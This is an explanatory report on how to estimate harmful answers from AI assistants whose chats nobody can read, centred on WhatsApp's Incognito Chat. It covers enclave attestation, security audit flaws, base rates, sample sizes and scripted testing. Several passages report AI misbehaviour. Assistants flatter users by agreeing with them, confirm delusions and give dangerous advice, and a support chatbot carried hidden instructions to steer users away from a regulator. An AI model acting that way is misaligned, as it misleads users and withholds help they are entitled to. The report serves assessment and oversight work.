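# Assessing harms from AI assistants whose outputs no outsider can observe

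## How an assistant works inside an encrypted chat, and who can see its answers

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. Many people now use such assistants inside a messaging app rather than on a separate website. In WhatsApp, which Meta owns, a user can tap an icon or type "@Meta AI" to ask Meta's assistant a question. The questions are often personal. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, which announced a new private mode on 13 May 2026, mentions health issues, loan details and career advice.

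Some of an assistant's answers are wrong, and a few are dangerous. An assistant may give the same wrong dose of a children's medicine to several thousand parents in a month. Each parent sees one answer, has nothing to compare it with, and may never find out. If a newspaper printed that dose, a doctor who read it could write in, and the paper could print a correction. Researchers and regulators see none of the assistant's answers. Until recently the company running the assistant could search its own records, but Meta built the new Incognito Chat with Meta AI so that Meta cannot read the conversations either. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asked who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker cannot see the questions. A company that deploys such an assistant, or a regulator that oversees it, has to estimate how often it gives false or harmful answers,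 and bring that number down, without reading people's chats. The difficulty depends on who can read which parts of a conversation.

### Why a model on a server breaks the usual picture

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys to read it. The sender's phone scrambles the message, WhatsApp's servers carry the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone restores the text. Because WhatsApp never has the keys, it can't tell whether a message it delivers is about a medical diagnosis or a bank loan.

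End-to-end encryption works because there is a person with a phone at each end. A large language model needs far more computing power than a phone has, so it runs on racks of graphics processors in a data centre. It can't process encrypted text, so the question must exist in readable form on a server, if only for a few seconds.

Encryption between the phone and the company's server protects the text from eavesdroppers on the way, but not from the company. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, a paper on Meta's announcement, the law professors Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire (2026) point out that whether a system counts as end-to-end encrypted depends on which parties one treats as the "ends". If the company's server is an end, the label fits even though the company can read everything. The word "encrypted" therefore doesn't establish who can read a chat with an assistant,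 which depends on where the text becomes readable and who controls that machine.

### Four arrangements

The ordinary Meta AI on WhatsApp is a provider-readable chat, meaning that the company running the assistant can read the conversation but outsiders cannot. According to Christakis and Swire, the question and the answer leave the end-to-end encrypted route and reach Meta's servers in readable form, as with any other cloud chatbot. Users do not always realise this. In November 2026 the Indian newspaper Madhyamam was still warning readers that not all of WhatsApp's AI features get the protection that messages to friends and family get.

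Other companies can put their own bots on WhatsApp by registering a business account. On its *Trust & Safety* page for businesses, Meta promises that the same encryption protects these messages until they reach the intended recipient, which here is the business. The same page says that Meta hosts the Cloud API, the service through which businesses connect their software to WhatsApp. Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* notes that businesses may keep the messages people send them on Meta's servers for processing. So the bot's operator reads the conversation, and Meta's servers may handle the text on the operator's behalf. If the operator rents its language model from a third company, it passes the text to that company too. A regulator who wants to know what such a bot told people may have to ask two or three firms.

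A small model can also run on the phone, so the text never leaves the device and no provider takes part in the conversation. Such a model is weaker, and Meta gives the limits of on-device processing as a reason for building its server system. A researcher can still install the same app and question the same model, but nobody learns what other users asked it.

The last arrangement, provider-blind chat, runs the large model on the company's server but is designed to prevent the company from reading the conversation. Incognito Chat is the first mass-market product to apply this to a whole conversation with a chatbot.

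| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who can read the conversation, besides the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Meta AI on WhatsApp (provider-readable) | Meta's servers | Meta |
| Another company's bot on a business account (provider-readable) | Servers of the operator or its supplier | The operator, any model supplier, and potentially Meta where it hosts the messages |
| On-device model | The user's phone | Nobody, unless the app sends data back |
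| Incognito Chat (provider-blind) | Enclaves in Meta's data centres | Nobody, as long as the enclave holds; web searches are an exception |

### Enclaves and attestation

Provider-blind chat depends on an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated part of a server that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Meta uses AMD processors that encrypt the enclave's memory with keys the rest of the machine never receives. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data, as does the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. Nvidia graphics processors with a similar protected mode do the heavy computation for the language model.

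A user's phone cannot look inside a data centre, so it needs evidence that an enclave is really there. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software is running inside an enclave. When the enclave starts, the AMD chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The chip then signs a report containing this fingerprint with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip at manufacture. The WhatsApp app carries AMD's root key, which it uses to check that a genuine AMD chip produced the signature.

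A valid fingerprint proves only that a particular program is running, and that program could copy every message to Meta. To address this, Meta submits the fingerprint of each release to a public log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and promises to give researchers the matching program files. The app won't connect to any enclave whose software lacks a signed entry in the log. Meta could still write a version that spies on users, but it would have to register that version in the log, and people would have to examine it to discover the spying.

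### Incognito Chat, step by step

Incognito Chat uses Private Processing, a system Meta first introduced to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. The most detailed description is Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a technical white paper now in its third version (20 October 2026).

Before the first question, the app collects anonymous credentials from Meta, which are tokens that prove a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. Each token works a limited number of times, which lets Meta stop anyone from flooding the service. The app gets the public keys for the next steps from Fastly, an outside company that runs content-delivery servers. If Meta handed out the keys itself, it could give one person a unique key and recognise that person later.

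The app then wraps the request in a layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove, and sends it through a relay operated by Fastly. Fastly strips off the internet address and passes the package to the gateway, which removes the outer layer, checks the token and picks an enclave. Fastly can see who is connecting but can't read the package. Meta sees only a valid token and an inner package it cannot open. A contract bars the two companies from pooling their records. If they did, they could work out who was using the service, but they would still lack the keys to the text.

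In the next step, attestation, the phone sends a random number and the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a report that links the random number, the new public key and the fingerprints of the software. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key and looks for its own random number, which shows that the report is new. It also checks that Cloudflare has signed for the software, that the entry has not expired and that Meta has not revoked it. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection before sending any of the question.

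The phone sends the question only now, encrypted with a key it shares with the enclave. Inside the enclave, a program called the orchestrator decrypts the question and passes it to the language model, which runs in its own enclave. The two enclaves attest to each other in the same way. The system can also include other models, such as safety classifiers, which label a prompt or an answer as harmful or not. The orchestrator keeps no data between requests, so the phone has to send the conversation so far with each new message.

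The enclave encrypts the answer and returns it through either the relay or WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers, and the phone decrypts it. The orchestrator has no database and writes no message to disk. The model discards its working memory along with the request. On the phone, the conversation disappears by default when the user leaves it. This is meant to protect privacy, but it also means that if an answer later turns out to have hurt someone, neither Meta nor, in most cases, the user has a copy of it.

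Meta states that for some features the phone uses the relay only while choosing an enclave, and then exchanges encrypted messages with that enclave directly. Meta may then see the user's internet address, so the user's identity is less well protected than the text, which Meta still cannot read.

### What still leaves the enclave

Web search is the largest exception. A language model's training data doesn't cover the latest events, so a question about last night's match or a new medicine recall may need a search. A model inside the enclave then writes a query from the user's question and the relevant context. The query goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, and from there to an outside search company. Meta caps each query at 100 characters, allows at most five per prompt, and does not attach the user's identity to them. Users can see the exact queries and can switch web search off.

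Five queries of 100 characters total 500 characters, enough to contain much of a short question. If a parent described a sick child at length, for example, the enclave might send out "ibuprofen dose 2 year old 11 kg", which reveals the subject and some details but not the person. A query that included a name or a small town would reveal more, whatever Meta does about linking. The queries would also be a poor sample for studying harm, because they lean towards news and other things the model does not already know, and they contain only a hint of the question and none of the answer.

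The enclave also exports filtered error logs and numerical counters so that engineers can keep the service running. The length of an answer is partly visible from outside. The auditors rated this leak as low in severity, and Meta has not fixed it. Users who turn on in-app transparency reports can export a record of their own requests.

Meta also withholds much of what a researcher into harmful answers would want. It releases the program code to eligible researchers, and an outsider can verify, with effort, that the code does not copy messages. But whether the assistant gives sound medical advice depends mostly on the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. The log holds only their fingerprints, from which an outsider can tell that they have changed but not how.

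### What the auditors found

Meta hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to attack the design before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

Several of the serious flaws arose because the enclave accepted input that the fingerprint did not cover. Meta's system, for instance, read a configuration file after the chip had measured the software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that an insider could have used this file to load malicious code, which might have copied every message to a secret server while the enclave still passed attestation. The fingerprint also did not cover the tables that describe the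 machine's hardware, so a hostile hypervisor could have used false tables to add fake devices with permission to read the enclave's memory.

Another flaw was that the attestation report originally contained no random number from the phone. Someone who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, later set up a fake server anywhere, and received the messages of every user who connected to it. Meta fixed this by adding the random number described above.

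By the end of the review, Meta had fully resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and left eight open, all of low or informational severity. Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight high-severity flaws before deployment, but the audit's table lists six of them as resolved and two as partly resolved.

The first of those two weaknesses was that the phone could tell it was talking to a genuine AMD processor but not whether the processor was in one of Meta's data centres. Meta now publishes the identities of its chips in the log, which helps, though Hess and colleagues note that this does not fully establish where a chip came from or whether someone has tampered with it. The weakness matters because a person with physical access can sometimes extract a chip's secret key. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, points out that if somebody forced Meta to extract such a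 key, any computer could use it to pose as an enclave, and users' phones would send it their messages. When Meta first presented the system, it acknowledged that researchers had repeatedly got round the guarantees of enclaves. The auditors did not attempt any physical attack.

The other partly resolved issue is reproducibility. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and confirm that the result has the fingerprint in the log. They have to examine the finished program files instead, which is slower and less certain. A second security firm, NCC Group (2025), reported 21 findings and similarly concluded that full transparency would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation.

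Both firms examined the message-summarising service more than a year before Incognito Chat appeared. Their work is good evidence that the underlying protections are real and that Meta fixes the problems reviewers find. It is weaker evidence about parts that came later, such as web search in a long conversation. Both audits assessed secrecy, so even a perfect result would not show whether the answers are any good.

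### The limits of the log

TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (August 2026) noted that the public log, which is meant to let outsiders verify the system, had also come under scrutiny. The log has separate sections, called namespaces, for different kinds of component. The white paper lists 12 namespaces, and Cloudflare numbers the entries in each by epoch.

An epoch is a counter that rises by one each time Cloudflare signs a new entry. Meta describes weekly releases of the basic enclave software and a revocation list that it publishes every three hours, so the counters for those sections should rise steadily, and a researcher can check whether they do. But a researcher cannot tell from the counters whether a release is harmless, because that requires obtaining the program files and reading them.

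Meta concedes a related limit in a footnote, which is that its log is "a simple log maintained by a third party", so outsiders must rely on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Some other transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that mathematically binds all entries together so that anyone can detect the removal or alteration of an old one. Hess and colleagues raised the dependence on Cloudflare in 2025 as an informational issue. Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two separate companies, and that future versions would replace trust in a third party with cryptographic proof. The October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

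### How far provider-blind chat has spread

Meta said in May 2026 that Incognito Chat would reach WhatsApp and its separate Meta AI app "over the coming months". TechRepublic observed that the launch page still used those words in August, so availability may have varied between countries. By 1 September, *Was Du schon immer wissen wolltest* (2026), on the German portal freenet, was recommending the mode for questions that readers do not dare to ask. If people follow that advice, sensitive questions will move to Incognito Chat first, and the conversations Meta can still read will become less representative of those it cannot.

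A second feature, Side Chat, would let a user consult Meta AI privately about an existing WhatsApp conversation, with the assistant reading the messages for context. Meta promised the feature in May, and WhatsApp had begun testing it by early July, according to *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (Sobotka, 2026). An assistant that misreads a family argument or a landlord's message gives bad advice about an everyday situation that no outside tester could have written down in advance.

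Apple preceded Meta with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 to run AI requests from its devices. Christakis and Swire judge the two designs essentially the same, since both run attested code in protected hardware and give the operator no access. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Christakis and Swire leave open whether the companies behind stand-alone chatbots, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will offer something comparable for at least some of their services. If those companies do, methods for measuring harm without reading chats would matter well beyond WhatsApp.

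### What differs from messages between people

Researchers have studied false rumours on WhatsApp for about a decade, also without being able to read the messages. Their methods are the obvious starting point, but an assistant's answer differs from a forwarded rumour in ways that make some of those methods more useful and others nearly useless.

The provider writes one side of the conversation. Meta only carries the messages two people exchange on WhatsApp, but when one of the parties is Meta AI, Meta has chosen the model and written its instructions, and a single change to either can alter the answers every user gets. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes an episode in October 2026 involving hidden text in WhatsApp's help pages that instructed an AI not to point users with certain complaints to a data protection regulator. WhatsApp said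 that the instructions were for its customer support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them. That chatbot is a different product from Incognito Chat, but the instructions applied to every user with the same kind of complaint. No single user could have noticed the pattern, and outsiders learned of the instructions by accident.

Control over one side of the conversation also makes harm easier to measure. An assistant will answer a researcher's question much as it answers anyone else's, so researchers can sample its behaviour without access to private chats. They can't rerun a rumour in the same way, because its spread depends on what millions of people choose to pass on. But without access to the chats, researchers don't know what people really ask the assistant, how they word it, or how many messages came before.

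The answers are also mostly unique. A rumour on WhatsApp is usually the same text, picture or video passed from phone to phone, so a researcher who collects it once can recognise it again, and a fact-checker can write one correction for all the copies. An assistant writes each answer afresh from the wording of the question and the conversation so far, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. If it tells two parents the same wrong dose, it will probably do so in different sentences, and a list of known false messages would catch neither answer. Finding the error requires comparing what the answers mean, which normally requires a person or another model to read them.

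Finally, an answer can do harm without being forwarded. Suppose users ask an assistant two million questions about medicine doses in a month, and one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong. A cap on forwarding would stop none of those 2,000 dangerous answers, each in a separate chat. Fact-checkers who wait for a false claim to become popular would miss them too, because each has only one reader. But if a user copies an answer into a family group, it can spread like any other rumour, and usually nothing in the text shows that a machine wrote it.

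## Deciding what counts as harm and how much data is enough

A figure such as one dangerous answer in a thousand means little without knowing what counts as dangerous, whether the thousand are answers, conversations or users, and which population they come from. An assessor should write down the harm, the unit and the population before collecting any data, because anyone who sees the data first can pick the definition that gives the number they want. One usable definition might be "the share of conversations about children's medicines, among adults using the assistant in Portuguese in October, in which it recommends more than the maximum dose on the package leaflet". With that definition already written down, a company that finds 40 such conversations can't then decide that only double doses count.

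### Four kinds of harm

A false answer states something untrue, such as the wrong date for an election. A grader can usually judge this from a single answer, given the question and a reliable source from the same day. The source's date matters because a correct answer about a medicine recall, for example, may be wrong a few days later.

Advice can be dangerous without containing a false statement. Ibuprofen is an ordinary suggestion for a headache, but a risky one for a user who mentioned a stomach ulcer four messages earlier. The grader therefore needs to see the conversation before the answer, unless the advice would endanger almost anyone.

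The conversation is the natural unit for judging whether an assistant failed to direct a person in crisis to help, because an assistant that leaves a helpline out of one reply may still offer it in the next. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a scoring guide called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Under the guide, a chatbot gets the worst rating if it fails to provide crisis resources when the user needs them, discourages human support, or doesn't escalate an immediate risk.

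Scores on single messages can be much higher than scores on conversations. In Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7% and 78%. The longer test also penalised faults such as pushing resources on the user too hard, so length doesn't explain the whole gap.

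Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Partnership on AI (2026), a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, notes that the industry has no common view of how to identify suicidal thoughts or respond appropriately. There is similar disagreement about delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user that no aircraft can do this and suggests calming exercises. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven criteria for such replies. Two of the criteria count challenging a delusion and giving practical advice as faults, so OpenAI's example would apparently fail both.

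Some harm builds up over many sessions, as when a user comes to rely on the assistant for every decision or sinks deeper into a false belief. This harm can't be detected from a single answer, or often even from a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until they are read alongside an earlier chat. OpenAI's remedy is to keep short safety notes from one conversation to the next. Meta can't link a user's sessions in Incognito Chat, which keeps nothing between sessions and hides who is asking. Measuring this harm means following consenting users for weeks, and they may differ from users who decline.

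### How the denominator changes the figure

The best-known base rates come from ChatGPT, whose conversations OpenAI can read. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of risk, each as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Signs in what users write | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
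| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message share is lower because even a user in distress mostly writes about other things. If 1,000 users each send 50 messages in a week, and ten messages from one user mention suicide, that is 0.1% of users but 0.02% of messages. OpenAI's two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. The gap would be wider if both used the same definition.

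The period also matters, since more people will show such signs at least once in a year than in any one week. The size of the service matters too. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the October rate of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million people would show such signs each week.

All these figures describe what users write, but calculating a harm rate also requires knowing how often the assistant responds badly. Suppose it fails 5% of those 1.35 million people. A critic could describe this as failing one suicidal user in 20, and the company as failing 0.0075% of its users. Both figures would be correct, and a report should give both. OpenAI said an update had cut the rate of inadequate replies on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after, so outsiders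 can't work out how many people were affected.

### Why a provider-blind service may differ

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring harm itself. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In 0.076% of them, the assistant risked seriously distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The researchers call this distortion "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user came to believe. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief. They regard this figure as a lower bound because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

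Their rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of what they call disempowerment, which also covers handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The share was about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of use. A different mix of topics would therefore change the overall rate even if the assistant stayed the same. Suppose personal topics have a rate of 6% and everything else 1%. The overall rate would be 1.5% if personal topics made up a tenth of a service's conversations, and 3.5% if they made up half.

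Incognito Chat probably gets a larger share of personal questions. Meta advertises it for "deeply sensitive or personal" questions, and in a survey by the health research group KFF, reported by PBS, about three-quarters of US adults said they worry about the privacy of health information that people give to chatbots. Research on questionnaires suggests that privacy changes what people disclose. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled experiments with 125,672 people and found that they admitted more undesirable behaviour on a computer than on paper, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive. An earlier review that it cites found that reports of illegal drug use rose by a median factor of 1.3 when no interviewer asked the questions.

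The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared a chatbot that said it would forget the conversation with one that said it would remember. The chatbot that said it would forget made people more comfortable talking about loneliness if that was the first topic, but the difference disappeared if they had chatted about hobbies the day before.

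None of this yields a reliable conversion factor. An assessor can use rates from ChatGPT or Claude as a rough prior, meaning an estimate held before seeing new data. For sensitive harms, that estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

### How many conversations an assessor needs

If an assessor grades n conversations and finds no harm, the true rate of harm may still be above zero, so the useful result is the highest rate that remains plausible. If each conversation independently has probability p of harm, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this chance equal to 0.05 and solves for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

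If n conversations include no harmful ones, an assessor can be about 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety. To show that a harm rate is below 0.01%, an assessor needs 3/0.0001, or 30,000, conversations, none of them harmful.

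The minimum of 30,000 conversations is enough only if none of them is harmful. One harmful conversation raises the requirement to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. An assistant with a true rate of 0.005%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of having no harmful conversations in 30,000. A regulator who wants a good assistant to pass should choose a larger sample and decide beforehand how many harmful conversations it may contain.

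The conversations must also be independent, and several from the same person usually aren't, because someone who asks about one medicine tends to ask about it again. Suppose each user contributes ten conversations, and the correlation between harm in any two of them is 0.1. The effective sample size is then smaller by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 30,000 conversations provide about as much information as 16,000 independent ones.

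Prior knowledge can also increase the amount of data needed. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that an analyst who has seen no events should still use other available knowledge. Suppose figures from a service whose conversations the provider can read lead an assessor to start as if they had already seen three harmful conversations in 10,000. After 30,000 more conversations with no harm, the combined total is three in 40,000 and the upper bound is about 0.016%, which is above the target. The weight given to the prior is a judgement, so the assessor should publish the result with and without it.

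Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is low. Estimating a rate p with a margin of error d at 95% confidence takes a sample of 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² conversations. For a rate of 0.15% and a margin of a fifth of that, 0.03 percentage points, the sample is about 64,000 conversations, including about 96 cases of harm. Any rare harm takes about 96 cases to estimate with the same relative precision, so a rate of 0.01% would need about 960,000 conversations.

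Ordinary surveys are far too small to measure rare harms. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) drew on 3,488 US adults to study how Americans use chatbots for health. A harm affecting 0.15% of them would appear in about five people. Random sampling is also a slow way to find the conversations that matter most. At OpenAI's rate, an assessor would have to sample 200,000 weekly users to find 300 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, and finding no failures among those 300 would only show that the assistant fails fewer than 1% of such users. This is why OpenAI also uses deliberately hard test cases, though it warns that the error rates on them are not representative of ordinary use.

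### Weighting by severity

A simple count of harms gives a wrong film release date the same weight as advice to take a fatal dose of a drug. Suppose version A of an assistant produces 200 minor and two severe harms in 100,000 conversations, and version B produces 100 minor and six severe. B looks almost twice as safe by total count, with 106 harms to A's 202. But if a severe harm counts as 50 minor ones, A scores 300 and B scores 400, so A is safer.

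The weight of 50 is a value judgement, so it helps to publish the weight at which the ranking changes, which is 25 in this example. Anyone who thinks a severe harm is more than 25 times as bad as a minor one should prefer A. The assessor should also report the raw counts, because the difference between two and six severe cases could easily be due to chance.

### Whether graders agree

Graders have to decide which answers are harmful, and percentage agreement is a poor guide to how well they do this. Suppose two graders read 1,000 answers and each flags 20, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 97% of the answers, nearly all of them harmless, but disagree on 30 of the 35 that either grader flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and in this example it is 0.23.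 *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of experts and found agreement of 78% to 87%, but kappa values of only 0.33 to 0.39.

Expert raters don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists held different but coherent views of good care. For example, one put safety first, while another cared most about keeping the person engaged. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement.

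Narrower questions seem to help raters agree. Reese and colleagues' two raters reached a kappa of 0.80 using seven yes-or-no criteria for psychosis. The six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study reached 0.77 on a similar measure, but they all worked for one company, trained together and received feedback along the way. Even so, their most common disagreement was between the best and worst ratings. Their overall agreement shows that people can apply the guide consistently, but it doesn't show that the guide is right.

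People can't grade 64,000 conversations quickly, so assessors increasingly use language models. The three models that Reese and colleagues tested reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against the human consensus, and a majority vote of the three did no better than the best one alone. In Bentley and colleagues' study, overall agreement was good, at 0.77 to 0.82, but the models identified only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had placed in the most harmful category. Running the same model again mostly gave the same ratings, so repetition would not have found the ones it missed. Newer models may grade better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, but an assessor has to check that for each harm and language.

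Model graders also err in different directions. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found them more generous than people when judging whether a refusal was psychologically sound. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they can find too many problems. When researchers asked Anthropic's model to name a problem in every conversation, it found one every time, however trivial. Anthropic advises giving the model a "nothing notable" option and using fixed categories rather than free descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

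When harms are rare, most of the conversations a model grader flags can be false alarms. If ten conversations in 100,000 are harmful, a grader that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will report about 1,008. To correct the count for false alarms and missed harms, an assessor needs people to regrade a random sample of the conversations the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

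## Testing the assistant with scripted questions

Researchers can test an assistant without seeing anyone's private messages by opening their own accounts, asking it prepared questions and grading the answers. This works even on Incognito Chat, because the researchers can read the answers on their own phones. The test measures how the assistant responds to known questions but not how often real users ask them, so the results alone don't give a rate of harm.

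### How to run one

The scripted questions should reflect what people want to know rather than the failures researchers expect. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's AI-written summaries on 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Search queries are the closest public substitute for conversations that outsiders can't read, though people also use chatbots for other things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) looked at 50 conversations between people and language models, most of which were about recommendations, feelings or general questions about politics and morals. Only 12 answers contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. A test made up only of factual questions would have missed most of what these people used the models for.

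Each question then needs versions for several languages, regions and wordings. The correct answer may depend on the region, as with an emergency number or the brand name of a medicine. Wording matters because assistants tend to agree with the person asking. For example, a tester might ask how much ibuprofen a two-year-old can have, then ask again as a parent whose neighbour recommends two large spoonfuls. A toolkit from the EBU and BBC, two broadcasting bodies whose joint study appears below, lists undue sensitivity to wording among the faults to look for.

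The test should also have the assistant compose its own answer, because people on WhatsApp don't give it a list of options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with five options. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17%, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

Single questions are not enough to test for harms that depend on earlier messages, as the lower scores of Anthropic's models in longer crisis scenarios suggest. A tester can write the user's side of a conversation in advance, but the next line may not fit what the assistant just said. Alternatively, a person or a second language model can play the user and react to each answer, as in the study by Bentley and colleagues. This makes the conversation more natural but harder to repeat exactly.

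Testers should ask the assistant each question many times, because its answers vary. Suppose it gives a dangerous dose in 5% of its answers to one question. A single try will probably miss the fault. Twenty tries have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 60 tries.

For every answer, the tester records the date, country, app version, settings (such as whether web search was on) and whatever the company discloses about the model. In Incognito Chat, the tester also has to save the text immediately because the conversation disappears by default. Someone else then removes the assistant's name and gives the answers to graders, who judge them by the facts as they stood on the day of the test.

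### News: 45% with a significant problem

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests of this kind with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The organisers drew the questions from audiences' searches, for example "Can Trump run for a third term?", without regard to difficulty. The broadcasters asked each question in a new chat. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had rated significant.

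The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing. In 31% of answers, the source was missing, could not be verified or did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%. The 45% is therefore not the share of false answers, and which assistant looks worst depends on whether all significant problems are counted or only inaccuracies.

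| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy (not counting misquotations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but best on factual accuracy, so a regulator who cares about false statements and one who cares about traceable sources would reach opposite conclusions from the same answers.

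The results also depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The six questions with the worst results averaged 44%, and the six with the best averaged 15%. The study has about 90 answers to each of its 30 questions, so it gives solid evidence about those questions but much weaker evidence about news questions in general.

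The test also differed from ordinary use in two ways. Testers began each question by asking the assistant to use material from the tester's own broadcaster where possible, which few members of the public would do. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites and lifted the blocks only for the test, so the assistants had more to read than they had in ordinary use. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove their interest in the results.

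The BBC had run an earlier round by itself. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results. The EBU does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026, so it is unclear whether the improvement continued. Assistants have changed a great deal since June 2025, so the 45% is not a current figure.

### Health: hard questions and old models

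Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, including Meta AI, in February 2025. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), they judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic.

The team chose cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance because misinformation is common there. According to pslhub's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), they also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. This is a sensible way to find faults with only 50 questions, but the results don't estimate what a typical patient gets. The rate in everyday use could be much lower than 19.6%.

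The models were also old by the time the results came out. *BMJ Open* published the study in April 2026, 14 months after the test. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions tested, including Llama 3.3 for Meta AI and GPT-3.5 (November 2022) for ChatGPT. The EBU and BBC recorded GPT-4o as the default in free ChatGPT by May 2025 and a version of GPT-5 by that October. The free service had therefore replaced the tested ChatGPT model at least twice before the study was published.

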